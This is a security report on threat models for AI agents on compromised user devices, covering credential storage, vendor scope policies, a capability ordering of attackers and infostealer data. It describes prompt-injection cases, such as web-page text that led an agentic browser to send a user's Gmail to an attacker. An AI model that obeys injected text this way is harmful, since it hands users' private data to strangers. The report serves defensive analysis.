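# Threat models for AI agents on compromised user devices

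## Agents on user devices and how attackers are described

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a button, running a command or calling an online service, and ordinary software carries them out. Many agents run on the user's own laptop, inside a browser, a desktop app or a command-line tool, and use the logins available there. For example, an agent that sorts email reads the mailbox as the user, and one that deploys code does so with the user's keys. The client is the part of the system on the device (browser, extensions, app or tool, stored files and settings).

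Anyone who can read or change what is on a user's device may gain some of the agent's powers. People who evaluate the security of agents disagree about how to treat such an attacker. Some vendors consider attackers with access to the device out of scope, so they don't count a successful attack of that kind as a vulnerability in the product. Some researchers assume the attacker fully controls the device. Others assume the attacker controls only one component, such as a browser extension, and ask what the rest of the system can still withstand. Much of the disagreement depends on what the client holds and who can access it.

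### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks an agent to find last month's hotel invoice in their email and save it to an expenses folder. The client receives the request first and, before sending anything from the laptop, adds the earlier conversation, a description of the tools the model may call, and any standing instructions from the client's settings.

Several people can control those settings. According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, Claude Code, the company's command-line programming agent, combines settings from a file in the user's home directory, a personal file and a shared file in the project folder, and any managed settings that an employer deploys. These settings determine, among other things, which commands run without asking and which files the agent may not open. If a team commits the shared file to its code repository, everyone who clones the repository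 receives it. Some of the file's settings take effect only after the user marks the folder as trusted. Claude Code ignores some others when they come from a repository, in one case because, Anthropic says, a cloned repository must not be able to supply those values. Most edits take effect in a running session without a restart. A colleague who can merge changes to the repository can therefore alter how the agent behaves on someone else's laptop without using that laptop.

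The client then sends the request to its endpoint, the network address that receives the agent's requests and credentials. Claude Code runs locally but the model does not, so all prompts and model outputs cross the network. Anthropic's *Data policies* describes this data as encrypted in transit but not at rest. The endpoint is a setting because companies need to be able to change it to route model traffic through their own gateways. OpenAI's *Authentication* describes custom model providers for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic disables Claude Code's remote-control feature when the address points to another host, but Claude Code still sends its requests. Whoever runs the new endpoint receives the prompts and possibly the login too, and people disagree about whether that person counts as controlling the machine.

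### Credentials and who can read them

The credential sent with a request is usually a bearer token, a secret that works for whoever holds it. A session cookie is the token a website gives the browser after a login. An OAuth access token does the same job for an app and expires fairly soon, while a refresh token lasts longer and obtains new access tokens. An API key is a fixed string that identifies an account to a service, often until someone revokes it. A device-bound credential instead requires proof that the sender holds a key that nobody can copy off the device.

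According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, Claude Code on macOS stores its login in the Keychain, the operating system's encrypted credential store. If writing to the Keychain fails, as it may in a remote terminal session, Claude Code stores the login in a file instead. It also uses a file on Linux, where only the owning account can read and write it, and on Windows, where the file inherits the access rules of the user's profile folder. Codex stores its login in either a plaintext file or the operating system's credential store. OpenAI tells users to treat the file like a password. This is sensible advice because copying the file to a second machine is one of the fallback methods OpenAI documents for logging in there. Codex also refreshes its tokens before they expire, so an active session can last a long time without a new login.

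Tokens differ widely in what they give access to. The one-year token that Anthropic issues for unattended scripts can only make model requests, whereas a cookie for the user's mailbox gives access to the user's email.

A file that only its owner can read is still open to any program the owner runs. File permissions separate accounts, and malware that the user starts by accident runs under the user's account, as a same-user process without administrator rights. According to a comment in the Codex source code, from OpenAI's *[MCP] Add the ability to explicitly specify a credentials store*, other applications running as the same user can read credentials in the file, but only Codex can read those in the system store unless the user grants access. Storing credentials in files is still common. Netwrix, a security vendor, examined 14 popular AI tools across Windows, macOS and Linux and found that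 most credentials were stored in plaintext files at well-known or predictable locations in the home directory.

The agent in the example also needs access to the mailbox. It can get this through a tool server, a small program that connects the model to an outside service using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports finding long-term API keys stored in plaintext, often in files that every account on the machine could read. The firm found this problem in official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps and in third-party tools. On macOS, any user or process could also read Claude Desktop's configuration file, which can contain such keys.

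Besides malware, Trail of Bits names other ways that files on a user's device could be exposed. A flaw in unrelated software may let an outsider read them, other people may have accounts on a shared workstation, and a backup tool may copy the folder to cloud storage. The firm also found a case where write access mattered more than read access. A community-built server for the design tool Figma saved its token in a file that other accounts could also change, depending on the system's defaults. An attacker could replace the token with their own. The user would then keep working, but in the attacker's account, and the attacker would get every design saved there.

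### The reply, the action and the record

The model's reply proposes an action, here a search of the mailbox, and the client carries it out. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, stress that the action a model selects is not the same as the permission the system uses. The model chose only to search the mail, but the client runs the search with a login that could also delete mail.

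The search results, which include text that strangers wrote, then go back to the model in the next request. Chen and colleagues call such input mixed-trust by default, since one stream can hold the user's wishes, harmless page content and an attacker's text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this mix by placing text where a model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. Language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, so any tool that brings outside text into the conversation could let an attacker do this.

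Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* traces what can follow, using four trust zones, meaning regions between which data should not flow unchecked:

- the chat context, where the client keeps the conversation and runs the agent's loop
- third-party servers, chiefly the model provider's
- browsing origins, each website with the user's private data on it
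- the external network, including pages an attacker controls

Every tool moves data between zones. Text from the external network can enter the chat context, which is called injection. Private data can pass from a website into the chat, and data from the chat can change the user's state on a website, for example by logging the user in to a different account. Data from the chat can also leave for the external network. Injection alone lets an attacker plant false information in an answer. If the agent can also make outgoing requests, the attacker can obtain the chat. If a tool can also read sites where the user is logged in, the attacker can obtain data from those sites too, because the agentic browsers that Trail of Bits tested attached the user's cookies to the agent's own requests. In one demonstration, when the user asked for a summary, the agent followed instructions in an Instagram direct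 message and leaked contact names or fragments of other messages. Trail of Bits did not name the products because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure.

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes several exploits from April 2025. In each, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the contents of the user's Gmail went to the attacker's server. Perplexity's security lead credits the audit with helping the company close these gaps before release.

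Access to files on the laptop can be just as broad. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, but by default the sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. Anthropic notes that sandboxed commands can read most of the filesystem, including credential files, unless someone changes the settings.

Claude Code leaves a record of its work on the device after a task ends. It writes everything that passes through a tool into a plaintext transcript, including file contents, command output and pasted text, so if a command prints a password, the transcript will contain it. Anthropic states that the operating system's file permissions are the only protection, and that the agent deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default. Sessions from the desktop app are kept indefinitely unless the user or an administrator sets a limit. Trail of Bits found conversation logs from two other coding tools,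 Cursor and Windsurf, that any account on the machine could read. Such logs sometimes also contain API keys, because some tools prompt users to paste their keys into the chat.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what someone is protecting, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can do, and which attackers the model excludes. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation to evaluate fairness on HyperLedger Fabric* (2024), a paper on testing blockchain systems, instead describes an adversary by its goals, its capabilities, and assumptions about the conditions under which it may act. That scheme includes exclusions in the assumptions, but for agents on laptops they should be listed separately, because the argument between vendors and researchers is largely about which attackers to exclude.

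In Trail of Bits' audit of Comet, the asset to be protected was the user's private data, in practice the contents of a Gmail account. The attacker wanted a copy of that data and could only write a web page that the user would ask the agent to summarise. The published account doesn't explicitly exclude any attackers, but every exploit in it starts from a web page, and none involves a hostile program already on the laptop. The firm's work on tool servers instead assumes an attacker who can read local files and doesn't need to write anything the model sees. Neither result is much evidence about the other attacker.

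Of the four parts, "can do" most often hides a disagreement. For example, papers differ on what "malware" can do. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022), a paper on protecting web transactions from malware, criticises a well-known comparison of login schemes for assuming that malware only steals credentials passively and never manipulates the browser. The difference is large in practice, because a one-time code is of little use to a thief who copies it an hour later, but malware inside the browser can wait for the user to enter the code and then change the payment it approves.

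In formal work, *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) also models what an attacker can read separately from what it can corrupt.

### Six capabilities and a definition of "stronger"

Six capabilities are enough to describe the attackers that matter in this debate when the client runs on a user's device. The list is this report's own arrangement, not a standard.

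1. **Supply content.** The attacker writes text, a page or a file that the agent will read. Someone with this capability alone is a content attacker.
2. **Change a setting or endpoint.** The attacker alters how the client behaves or where it sends requests.
3. **Control one browser component.** The attacker runs an extension, for instance, with the powers that extension already has.
4. **Read the user's files and memory.** Token files, cookies and transcripts fall under this, as do secrets that programs hold while they run.
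5. **Change the user's files and memory.** The attacker can plant settings, edit stored conversations or replace a tool.
6. **Act as administrator.** The attacker can override the barriers that the operating system puts between accounts and between programs.

The capabilities are not independent. Someone who can change all of a user's files can change any setting stored in one, and can plant text for the agent to read. An administrator can do everything else on the list. A fair description of an attacker therefore includes whatever their access brings with it:

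| Attacker | Supply content | Change a setting or endpoint | Control a browser component | Read files and memory | Change files and memory | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page or email | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Contributor to a shared code repository | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Malicious browser extension | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Infostealer that copies and leaves | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
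| Same-user malware that stays | yes | yes | usually | yes | yes | no |
| Attacker with administrator rights | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

One attacker is stronger than another if they have all of the other's capabilities and at least one more. Formally, attacker A is stronger than attacker B exactly when C(B) ⊊ C(A), where C(X) is the set of attacker X's capabilities. A threat assumption is stronger the more capabilities it grants the attacker.

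This gives a partial order, in which only some pairs of attackers can be ranked. Malware that stays on the laptop is stronger than an infostealer, which copies passwords, cookies, tokens and files and sends them to its operator. An infostealer and a malicious repository contributor can't be ranked against each other. The infostealer can read the whole home directory, but it leaves after copying the tokens and so cannot redirect anything. The contributor can't open files on the laptop, but a settings file they commit may redirect the agent's requests. (The contributor may also obtain a login this way. Backslash Security, a vendor, saw a sign-in token arrive with redirected requests.) A defence that stops one of these attackers may do nothing about the other. The infostealer's row describes its behaviour more than its access, since a program running as the user could normally have changed files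 too. An evaluator who grants it only read access is assuming that such malware only reads files.

The definition follows earlier practice. *Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks* (2008) calls one adversary stronger than another if it can do everything the other can, and uses this ordering to extend proofs about one adversary to others. *SoK* (2024) arranges attackers on machine-learning models in a similar diagram, by what they know. The closest match is *Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking* (2019), which treats an attacker as a set of components and calls one attacker strictly less capable than another when its set is a proper subset of the other's.

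That last paper also orders attackers by power, comparing the security requirements each one can break. This ordering can differ from the ordering by capabilities. An extra capability adds no power if the attacker could already break every requirement it threatens, and a few capabilities can still give an attacker considerable power. In the Comet audit, the attacker who wrote the web page had one of the six capabilities and no access to the laptop, but obtained the user's email because the agent did the reading. The six capabilities describe an attacker's starting point, but how far the attacker gets from there depends on the agent, and only a test or an argument about the particular system can establish that.

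The words "strong" and "weak" can also mislead, because cryptographers often apply them to the defender's assumptions, and weaker assumptions mean a stronger attacker. *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) looks for the weakest assumptions under which a protocol still meets its goal, and shows that there may be several weakest sets, none weaker than another. In one of its examples, a party proves its presence by encrypting a fresh challenge under two secret keys, one layer inside the other. A forger needs both keys, so the protocol is safe if either one stays secret. A login that requires both a cookie and a key locked in the laptop's hardware is similar, because an infostealer that takes the cookie still needs the key.

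## The case for leaving a compromised device out of scope

Long before browsers contained agents, Google and Microsoft decided that an attack by software running under the user's own account, such as an infostealer, is not a vulnerability in the browser. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* gives the fullest explanation. Chromium is the open-source project that Chrome, Edge and several other browsers build on.

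The Chromium project sometimes receives reports that people can take over Chrome by planting a malicious code library where the browser will load it, or by changing the device's configuration. The project considers these attacks outside its threat model because someone who can log in as the user, or run programs with the user's privileges, can replace the browser's program files, change its settings, read all of the user's data and email it to themselves. It treats remotely operated malware the same way as a person at the keyboard, because the consequences are essentially the same.

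Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* explains the same rule for Edge, using reports that outsiders often submit in the hope of a reward. In one, someone opens Edge's password database on their own computer and can see their own passwords. In another, someone puts a code library into Edge's installation folder and Edge runs it. Microsoft comments that this second report shows only that a device can run code once someone has added code to it. Only an administrator can write to that folder, so anyone who can add the library could already create accounts or delete files.

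### The argument in four premises

The vendors' reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Code running as the user can already do whatever the user can do.
2. No application can give a serious guarantee against such code.
3. The operating system is the right place for the defence, because it decides what one program may do to another.
4. A vendor that accepts reports of such attacks spends effort on bugs whose repair protects nobody.

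If all four are true, a browser vendor should focus on attackers who don't yet have access to the device, such as people who write malicious web pages.

The first premise dates back at least to Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, an essay Scott Culp published in 2000. Under its first law, a computer no longer belongs to its owner once an attacker has persuaded the owner to run the attacker's program on it. The program can then do anything on the computer that the owner can, such as record keystrokes or alter every document. Microsoft added that no software vendor could fix this, because it results from how computers work.

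The second premise follows from the first, since the application is among the things the attacker can change. Encryption doesn't remove the problem, because a browser needs the key to fill in a stored password, and under the seventh law an attacker can find any key that the software can find. Edge encrypts stored passwords with a standard algorithm, and Windows protects the key. But Windows also lets an ordinary program run code inside another program that the same user is running, so malware can take the passwords from Edge's memory after Edge has decrypted them.

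Microsoft blames this on "extremely loose process separation" in desktop operating systems and on default user accounts that have too much power. One browser can't change those rules for every other program. Chromium's treatment of ChromeOS supports this third premise. If an employee gets around an employer's browser policy on a Windows laptop, Chromium generally considers it a local attack and out of scope. On ChromeOS, the same bypass may be a security bug, because the browser works closely enough with the operating system to offer stronger guarantees.

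The fourth premise is that security teams have limited attention. Microsoft was already investigating thousands of security reports a year when it published the laws, and Chromium releases more than 400 security fixes a year. One of the most common reports Chromium receives is that the browser's developer tools can show the password behind the dots on a login page. The dots are only meant to stop people from reading over the user's shoulder. Hiding the password in the developer tools would take engineering time and barely hinder a local attacker, because the password would still be in the browser's memory.

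The exclusion also affects how Chrome checks certificates. For some websites, Chrome normally accepts only certificates that involve particular keys, a check called key pinning. It skips this check if the certificate traces back to a private authority that someone has installed on the computer. Employers and antivirus products install such authorities to inspect traffic. The Chromium project acknowledges that malware can exploit this, but accepts the risk because anyone who can install such an authority can also change Chrome itself.

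Both vendors still accept reports of flaws that give an attacker access they didn't have before. If a program could use Chrome's updater to gain higher privileges, Chromium might treat that as a vulnerability. Microsoft acknowledged a bug in a feature that briefly kept an installer in the user's Downloads folder. An attacker with only a web page could have placed a malicious file in the same folder, and the installer might then have run it.

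### Typed text and page text

Chromium applies similar reasoning to AI features in Chrome, such as the Gemini assistant. It trusts whatever people type, paste or speak into a feature, and it doesn't trust the content of web pages. Its treatment of particular cases also depends on what harm results:

| What happens | How Chromium treats it |
|---|---|
| The user enters a prompt that makes the feature leak information or act | Not a security issue, even if someone tricked the user into pasting the prompt |
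| Page text, visible or hidden, influences the feature's output | Not a security issue without further harm to the user |
| Page text makes the feature offer a link that would leak information if the user followed it | Nothing new, because web pages can already supply links |
| Page text makes the feature leak information or take unintended actions | May be a security issue |
| Page content runs as code inside the feature | Chromium asks for a report |
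| Someone injects code into the feature with the developer tools | Does not demonstrate a vulnerability |

The exploits from the Comet audit, in which a web page caused the agent to send the user's email to an attacker, would belong in the fourth row. If the user had copied the same instructions from the page and pasted them into the assistant, the exploits would belong in the first row. Chromium doesn't treat the input box as a security boundary because many people copy and paste text as they use Chrome's features. This policy excludes more than infected machines, since the attacker in the pasting case has no software on the device.

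Malware that types into the box would presumably get the same trust as the user. This is consistent with the first premise, but it means a test of Chrome's AI features under these rules mainly covers the content attacker.

### Agent research that assumes a trusted host

Some academic work on agents also leaves compromised devices out of scope. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) assumes a single user running a browser agent on a "trusted host". The attacker controls text that the agent reads, including hidden text, and may run a whole website. The attacker can't change the user's instruction, the agent's code or the browser's own interface, and can't compromise the operating system.

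Within those limits, the researchers treat the language model as possibly compromised, so they don't trust its description of an action the user is about to approve. Their defence reads the recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit, displays them in a part of the browser that web pages can't draw on, and then compares them with what leaves the browser. In a benchmark of 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time without the defence, depending on the model, and never with it. The agent still completed 78% of legitimate tasks.

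This result depends heavily on a trusted host. Same-user malware that altered the browser could show the user a false approval card, so the 0% figure doesn't apply to such malware. Irshad and colleagues explain that the idea comes partly from hardware wallets, which show a transaction on their own trusted screen so that a compromised computer can't misrepresent it. Their defence shows the approval card on the computer itself, which is reasonable against a hostile web page but gives up the protection of a separate device.

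*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and three similar agents. Several protections failed "even under modest attacker capabilities". All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's context and enforced file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processed input. These findings give some practical support for leaving a compromised device out of scope, because a developer can reasonably deal first with attackers who need few capabilities to succeed.

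Pirch and colleagues also conclude that well-understood techniques from operating systems could mitigate many of the vulnerabilities. They recommend that agent developers use these techniques in their own software, so the third premise is not a reason for developers to skip this work.

### Protection without a guarantee

The argument is weakest in moving from the second premise to the fourth, because an application that cannot guarantee anything against same-user malware may still make theft harder.

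Chrome itself is the best evidence for this. In July 2024, Google announced App-Bound Encryption for Chrome on Windows, aimed at malware running as the logged-in user (Google, 2024). The older encryption protected cookies from other accounts on the computer but not from the user's own programs. Under the new scheme, a separate service with system privileges rejects decryption requests that don't come from Chrome. To get around this, malware must gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome, and antivirus software is more likely to detect either one. Google claimed that this would make theft more difficult and easier to detect, but didn't claim that it would stop theft.

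The protection didn't stop theft. By late September 2024, several infostealer developers were advertising ways around it, and BleepingComputer reported that researchers had confirmed two of them against the then-current version of Chrome. The makers of another infostealer said they had reversed the encryption in ten minutes. Google replied that the new behaviour matched the shift it had expected attackers to make, toward techniques that are easier to observe.

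Six months later, Harris (2025) reported for Google in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* that the protection had still brought "a substantial reduction in this type of account hijacking". By then more attackers were extracting cookies through Chrome's remote debugging feature, and Google restricted that too. Google then shipped several improvements to App-Bound Encryption, partly to counter existing attacks (*Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security*). Attackers kept finding loopholes into 2026, and Google patched them "with varying degrees of success", according to Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome’s stored data protection*.

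Google designed its newest defence, device-bound sessions, on the assumption that malware may copy a cookie. These sessions apply the idea of a device-bound credential to cookies, which makes a copied cookie less useful elsewhere. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) announced them for all Chrome users on Windows in April, in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, and said that session theft typically begins when a user accidentally downloads malware. In *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), Google promises business customers a lower risk of session theft even with malware on the device, although Chromium's FAQ still excludes infected machines from scope.

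The repeated bypasses support the second premise, but the drop in account hijacking, which Google inferred from its own monitoring, counts against the fourth. Bypasses can continue even as hijacking falls. Suppose malware can obtain the same cookie in several ways. The cheapest costs its operator c₁, including the risk of detection, and the next cheapest costs c₂. If the cookie is worth v to the thief, the theft is profitable whenever c₁ < v. After Chrome blocks the cheapest method, the theft is profitable only when c₂ < v. Accounts worth more than c₂ remain at risk, so the fix is no guarantee, but it protects every account for which c₁ < v ≤ c₂.

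The repair protects nobody when c₂ is about the same as c₁, as it is for the password hidden behind dots. It may protect many people when the attacker's remaining methods are slow or easy to detect. The fourth premise is therefore true of only some repairs, so a vendor has to estimate c₁ and c₂ to know whether it holds for a particular one.

The first premise also depends on the operating system. Johansson's *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1* re-examined the laws eight years after Culp's essay. On Windows 98, any program a user ran had full control of the computer. Later versions of Windows could stop a program in a standard account from taking over the system. Johansson still thought the first law held, because malware in a standard account can read the user's bank files and company documents without further privileges. The same reasoning applies to agents, since most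 of what they work with (mail, tokens, project files) belongs to the user's account.

However, separation between applications has improved even within one user account. Google designed App-Bound Encryption to tie data to a specific application, much as the Keychain already does on macOS. Microsoft has also softened the wording of *The immutable laws of security*, which now states that a computer is "not solely" the owner's once someone else's program runs on it.

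### What a vendor promises

Defenders of the exclusion have a good answer to the charge that Chrome contradicts itself, which is that a vendor can make attacks harder without promising a security boundary. Johansson explains that calling something a security boundary means the vendor accepts responsibility for fixing violations with a security patch, not that nobody can get through. Microsoft, for example, describes Edge's password encryption as mainly a deterrent and not a hard boundary.

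Microsoft's two sets of laws follow the same division. Microsoft kept its technical laws and later added ten laws of cybersecurity risk, the first of which defines success as ruining the attacker's return on investment. It explains that technical elements tend to be absolute, while risk is a matter of likelihood.

This answer resolves the apparent contradiction in Chrome's position, but it also limits "out of scope" to meaning that the vendor hasn't promised a repair. The attack may still be harmful, and customers comparing two agents may still have reason to consider it. An independent evaluator, who has no bugs to fix, can still measure how much harder each product's protections make an attack.

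In practice Google doesn't entirely separate obstacles from boundaries, and has treated at least one flaw as a vulnerability even though it helps only an attacker who is already on the device. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12439* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in App-Bound Encryption that let a local attacker obtain potentially sensitive information from memory. Chrome's team assigned the number and rated the flaw as medium severity. A few months earlier, the security firm VulnCheck had submitted another weakness in the same protection. That entry, NIST's *CVE-2025-34090* (2025), is now marked "Rejected", with the reason "Neither filed by Chrome nor a valid security vulnerability". The difference may lie in the flaws themselves or in who reported them.

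Critics also complained from the start that the immutable laws were a way for Microsoft to avoid fixing serious problems. They particularly objected to the third law, on physical access. Johansson confirms that people used it to dismiss several vulnerability reports, including one about a tool that could reset a Windows administrator's password from a start-up disk. After full disk encryption became practical and blocked many such attacks, Johansson concluded that the third law was the weakest of the first three, though it still held in some cases. Microsoft allows for a similar change in Edge, excluding theft of stored passwords only "until more defensible mitigations are put in place".

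## The case for assuming the device is already compromised

Chromium excludes infected machines from its threat model because a browser can't defend itself against a program running as the same user. The argument for including them starts from the same fact. If nobody can reliably stop malware from copying an agent's logins, designers should assume thieves already have some of those logins and decide in advance how much damage each login can do.

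This reasoning applies better to agents than to browsers. A browser maker mostly ships software that runs on the user's device, while a company that sells an agent usually also runs the service behind it, on computers that malware on the device doesn't touch. A thief who has copied a login can use it from another machine, but the requests still go to the company's servers, where the company can refuse them, limit them or cut them off.

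### What a thief can do with a copied login

Two-factor authentication protects the login itself. Afterwards, anyone who presents the session cookie counts as already logged in, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*. A thief with the cookie therefore needs neither the password nor the second factor. Okta, which sells login and identity software, describes ready-made "anti-detect" browsers that criminals can use to load stolen session data and route their traffic through another address, which hides a sudden change of country from the service.

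Removing malware from a laptop also doesn't revoke login tokens that have already been copied from it, so a clean laptop doesn't guarantee that its owner's logins are safe. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) summarises research by the cloud security company Wiz on how long such tokens last. Temporary credentials for Amazon's cloud (AWS) work for 1 to 12 hours. A stored AWS single sign-on login typically lasts up to 90 days, and its holder can use it to obtain new temporary credentials during that time. Google Cloud refresh tokens generally work until an administrator revokes them. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* reports that in the first half of 2026 criminal groups were using credentials that other groups had stolen months earlier in attacks on software suppliers.

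The service also has trouble distinguishing the thief from the agent, because a request with a stolen bearer token can look the same as one from the user's own software. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports a warning from Symantec's researchers that a thief with a developer's AI keys can act under that developer's identity and get past safeguards that assume a trusted user. Agents probably make this worse, since hundreds of requests at four in the morning would be odd for a person but are normal for an agent on a long job. When Anthropic warned customers about hijacked Claude accounts in August 2026, it told them to suspect theft if their usage had drained while they weren't using Claude. That sign is useful for someone who only chats with Claude, but someone who leaves agents running overnight could easily miss it.

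Services can still catch some thieves. Anthropic sent that warning because its own systems detected the activity. Okta notes that an employer can watch for its employees' credentials in stolen data and lock the accounts, or accept requests only from known network addresses. These checks use information beyond the token, and some work only after the thief has started using it.

Finally, one agent may hold logins to many services. *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, written by Rubín for the security company Gen, examines what infostealers collect from coding agents. The files can include access and refresh tokens for the AI service, plus keys in the settings for MCP tool servers, which connect the agent to source code, databases, ticketing systems or cloud accounts. A stolen settings file doesn't automatically give access to all of these, since some connections use short-lived credentials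 or ask the user to approve each login. Microsoft (2026) similarly notes that, in companies generally, a single working account can give access to many systems at once.

Stored agent conversations may also show the thief what is worth taking. Developers paste error logs, internal documents and unfinished code into their agents, and Rubín notes that these records can save an attacker days of reconnaissance. TechNadu's *Infostealer Evolves to Target AI Agents, OpenClaw Configurations* describes an early case, analysed by the security firm Hudson Rock, in which an infostealer took an OpenClaw user's configuration and the agent's memory logs. The malware had no special feature for stealing agent data and collected folders by name.

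### Making a stolen credential worth less

Chrome's protections against cookie theft make cookies harder to steal. A designer who assumes that theft will happen anyway tries instead to make the stolen credential less valuable to the thief.

For the victim, the harm from one stolen credential is roughly

H = h₀ + r × min(T, D)

where h₀ is the harm the thief can do almost immediately, r is the further harm per day, T is the number of days until the credential expires, and D is the number of days until someone notices and revokes it. This is a simplification, but it separates measures that people often recommend together.

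Shorter token lifetimes reduce T. They work well against someone who resells AI usage, because that thief profits from each further day of access. They do little about h₀, because a thief who needs ten minutes to copy a mailbox or a chat history can use a token that lasts an hour, provided it still works when they receive it. Some of h₀ is also permanent, because revoking a token doesn't undo the exposure of personal information inside it. Okta found that 17.7% of one common kind of stolen token contained a name, email address or phone number in readable form.

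Narrower permissions reduce both h₀ and r. For example, a thief with the one-year token that Anthropic issues for unattended scripts could do little more than use up paid capacity.

Spending caps reduce r by limiting how much the thief can buy. Okta mentions three recent AI thefts, which cost one organisation nearly $1 million, another $600,000 in AI credits through a stolen API key, and a software architect $25,000. Okta probably chose these cases for their size, so they aren't typical, but a cap would limit such losses. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers cap a key's use.

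Claude subscriptions have a similar setting, according to Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026). To continue past the plan's limits, a subscriber must prepay for credits and choose either a monthly spending limit or unlimited spending. If the subscriber has turned on automatic reloading, a thief who empties the balance triggers another purchase. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* discusses users' reports of gift purchases that went through without a second check, such as a code from the bank. Such a check at payment would help even when the session looks normal.

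Short-lived access tokens, one of these measures, are difficult to use with agents. A person can easily log in again when a token expires every hour, but an agent that runs overnight has nobody to do so. The usual solution is a refresh token, which Okta recommends keeping in the operating system's credential store. If malware gets the refresh token anyway, the short life of each access token no longer helps much, and T in the formula becomes the lifetime of the refresh token. Device-bound credentials avoid this problem, though few services support them so far.

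### Evidence that thieves take AI credentials

The most detailed public count comes from Okta, which analysed a batch of infostealer logs released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The batch contained 5,871 folders, each from one infected machine, and the machines were in 162 countries. Sellers release some logs for free to attract subscribers to the rest.

Okta searched the logs for login cookies and counted how many had not expired on the release date. These are its figures for five of the services:

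| Service | Login cookies | Unexpired on 2 August | Machines with at least one | Share of all machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 | 30% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 | 7% |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 | 4% |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 | under 1% |

Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens. This seems to depend largely on Google, whose single login covers Gmail and its other services as well as its AI products. A Google cookie therefore doesn't show that the victim used AI, though it still matters for agents because they often work in the user's mailbox. The Anthropic row is more specific, but many of its 404 machines may have belonged to people who only chatted with Claude on the web.

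On the release date, 94% of the Google cookies were unexpired, compared with 29% of Anthropic's. The most likely explanation is that Google lets sessions last longer, although the two groups of cookies may have differed in age. If session length is the reason, Anthropic's shorter sessions had made most of its stolen cookies useless before the dump appeared.

Okta also counted JSON web tokens (JWTs). A JWT is a signed token that carries details of the user and their permissions, so a server can check it without looking anything up. The logs contained 44,791 unique JWTs, of which Okta judged 555, or 1.2%, to be probable logins for AI services. Most of the JWTs in the logs lasted between a few minutes and an hour. A separate search found 2,937 encrypted login tokens of a related type, most of them from OpenAI. Across both types, 1,843 tokens had not expired on the release date. (This is more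 than 555 because it includes the encrypted tokens.)

An unexpired token doesn't always work, since the user may have logged out or the service may have ended the session. The API keys are firmer evidence, because Okta found 24 that were still valid, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. That is a small number for nearly 6,000 machines, but an attacker could run up charges on each key until it was revoked or reached a cap.

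Wiz's research looks at what infostealers take overall, using data from NordStellar, a threat-intelligence company that collects authentication data stolen from infected machines. IntelFusions reports that AWS credentials made up 46% of the stolen secrets, Google Cloud credentials 13%, GitHub tokens roughly 10%, and AI platform credentials about 5%, mostly OpenAI API keys. These are shares of secrets, not machines, so a developer with ten AWS keys adds more to the total than someone with one. Many of the cloud and code credentials, which far outnumber the AI credentials, would have been on the laptop even without an agent.

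In late August 2026, Anthropic emailed customers to warn them that someone had stolen their Claude sessions with ordinary infostealers and had been consuming their paid usage. The malware included Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. Anthropic signed the affected users out and refunded unauthorised charges. It also removed their saved cards, because someone with a hijacked session can buy extra usage (Engadget, *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*).

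Anthropic said it had no reason to believe the malware was related to Claude. One affected user traced the infection to a pirated game. So an agent with no flaws of its own can lose its login because of something else the user installed. The email, as users shared it, does not include the number of affected accounts.

Malware developers have also started to target agents specifically. On 15 October 2026 Symantec described new versions of Aoki, an infostealer first seen earlier that year. Previous versions stole data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. The newest also steals files and tokens belonging to Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini, JetBrains AI Assistant and Kiro. Symantec doesn't know who runs it. About a week later Check Point Research described an infostealer named Aokigahara with similar targets, which Boero (2026) covered in *Alerte,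 un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude*. The similar names don't establish that the two are the same malware.

Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) describes a subscription-based infostealer with a module that steals data from eight AI and developer tools. Rubín found that another infostealer added AI agents to its collection rules almost every day.

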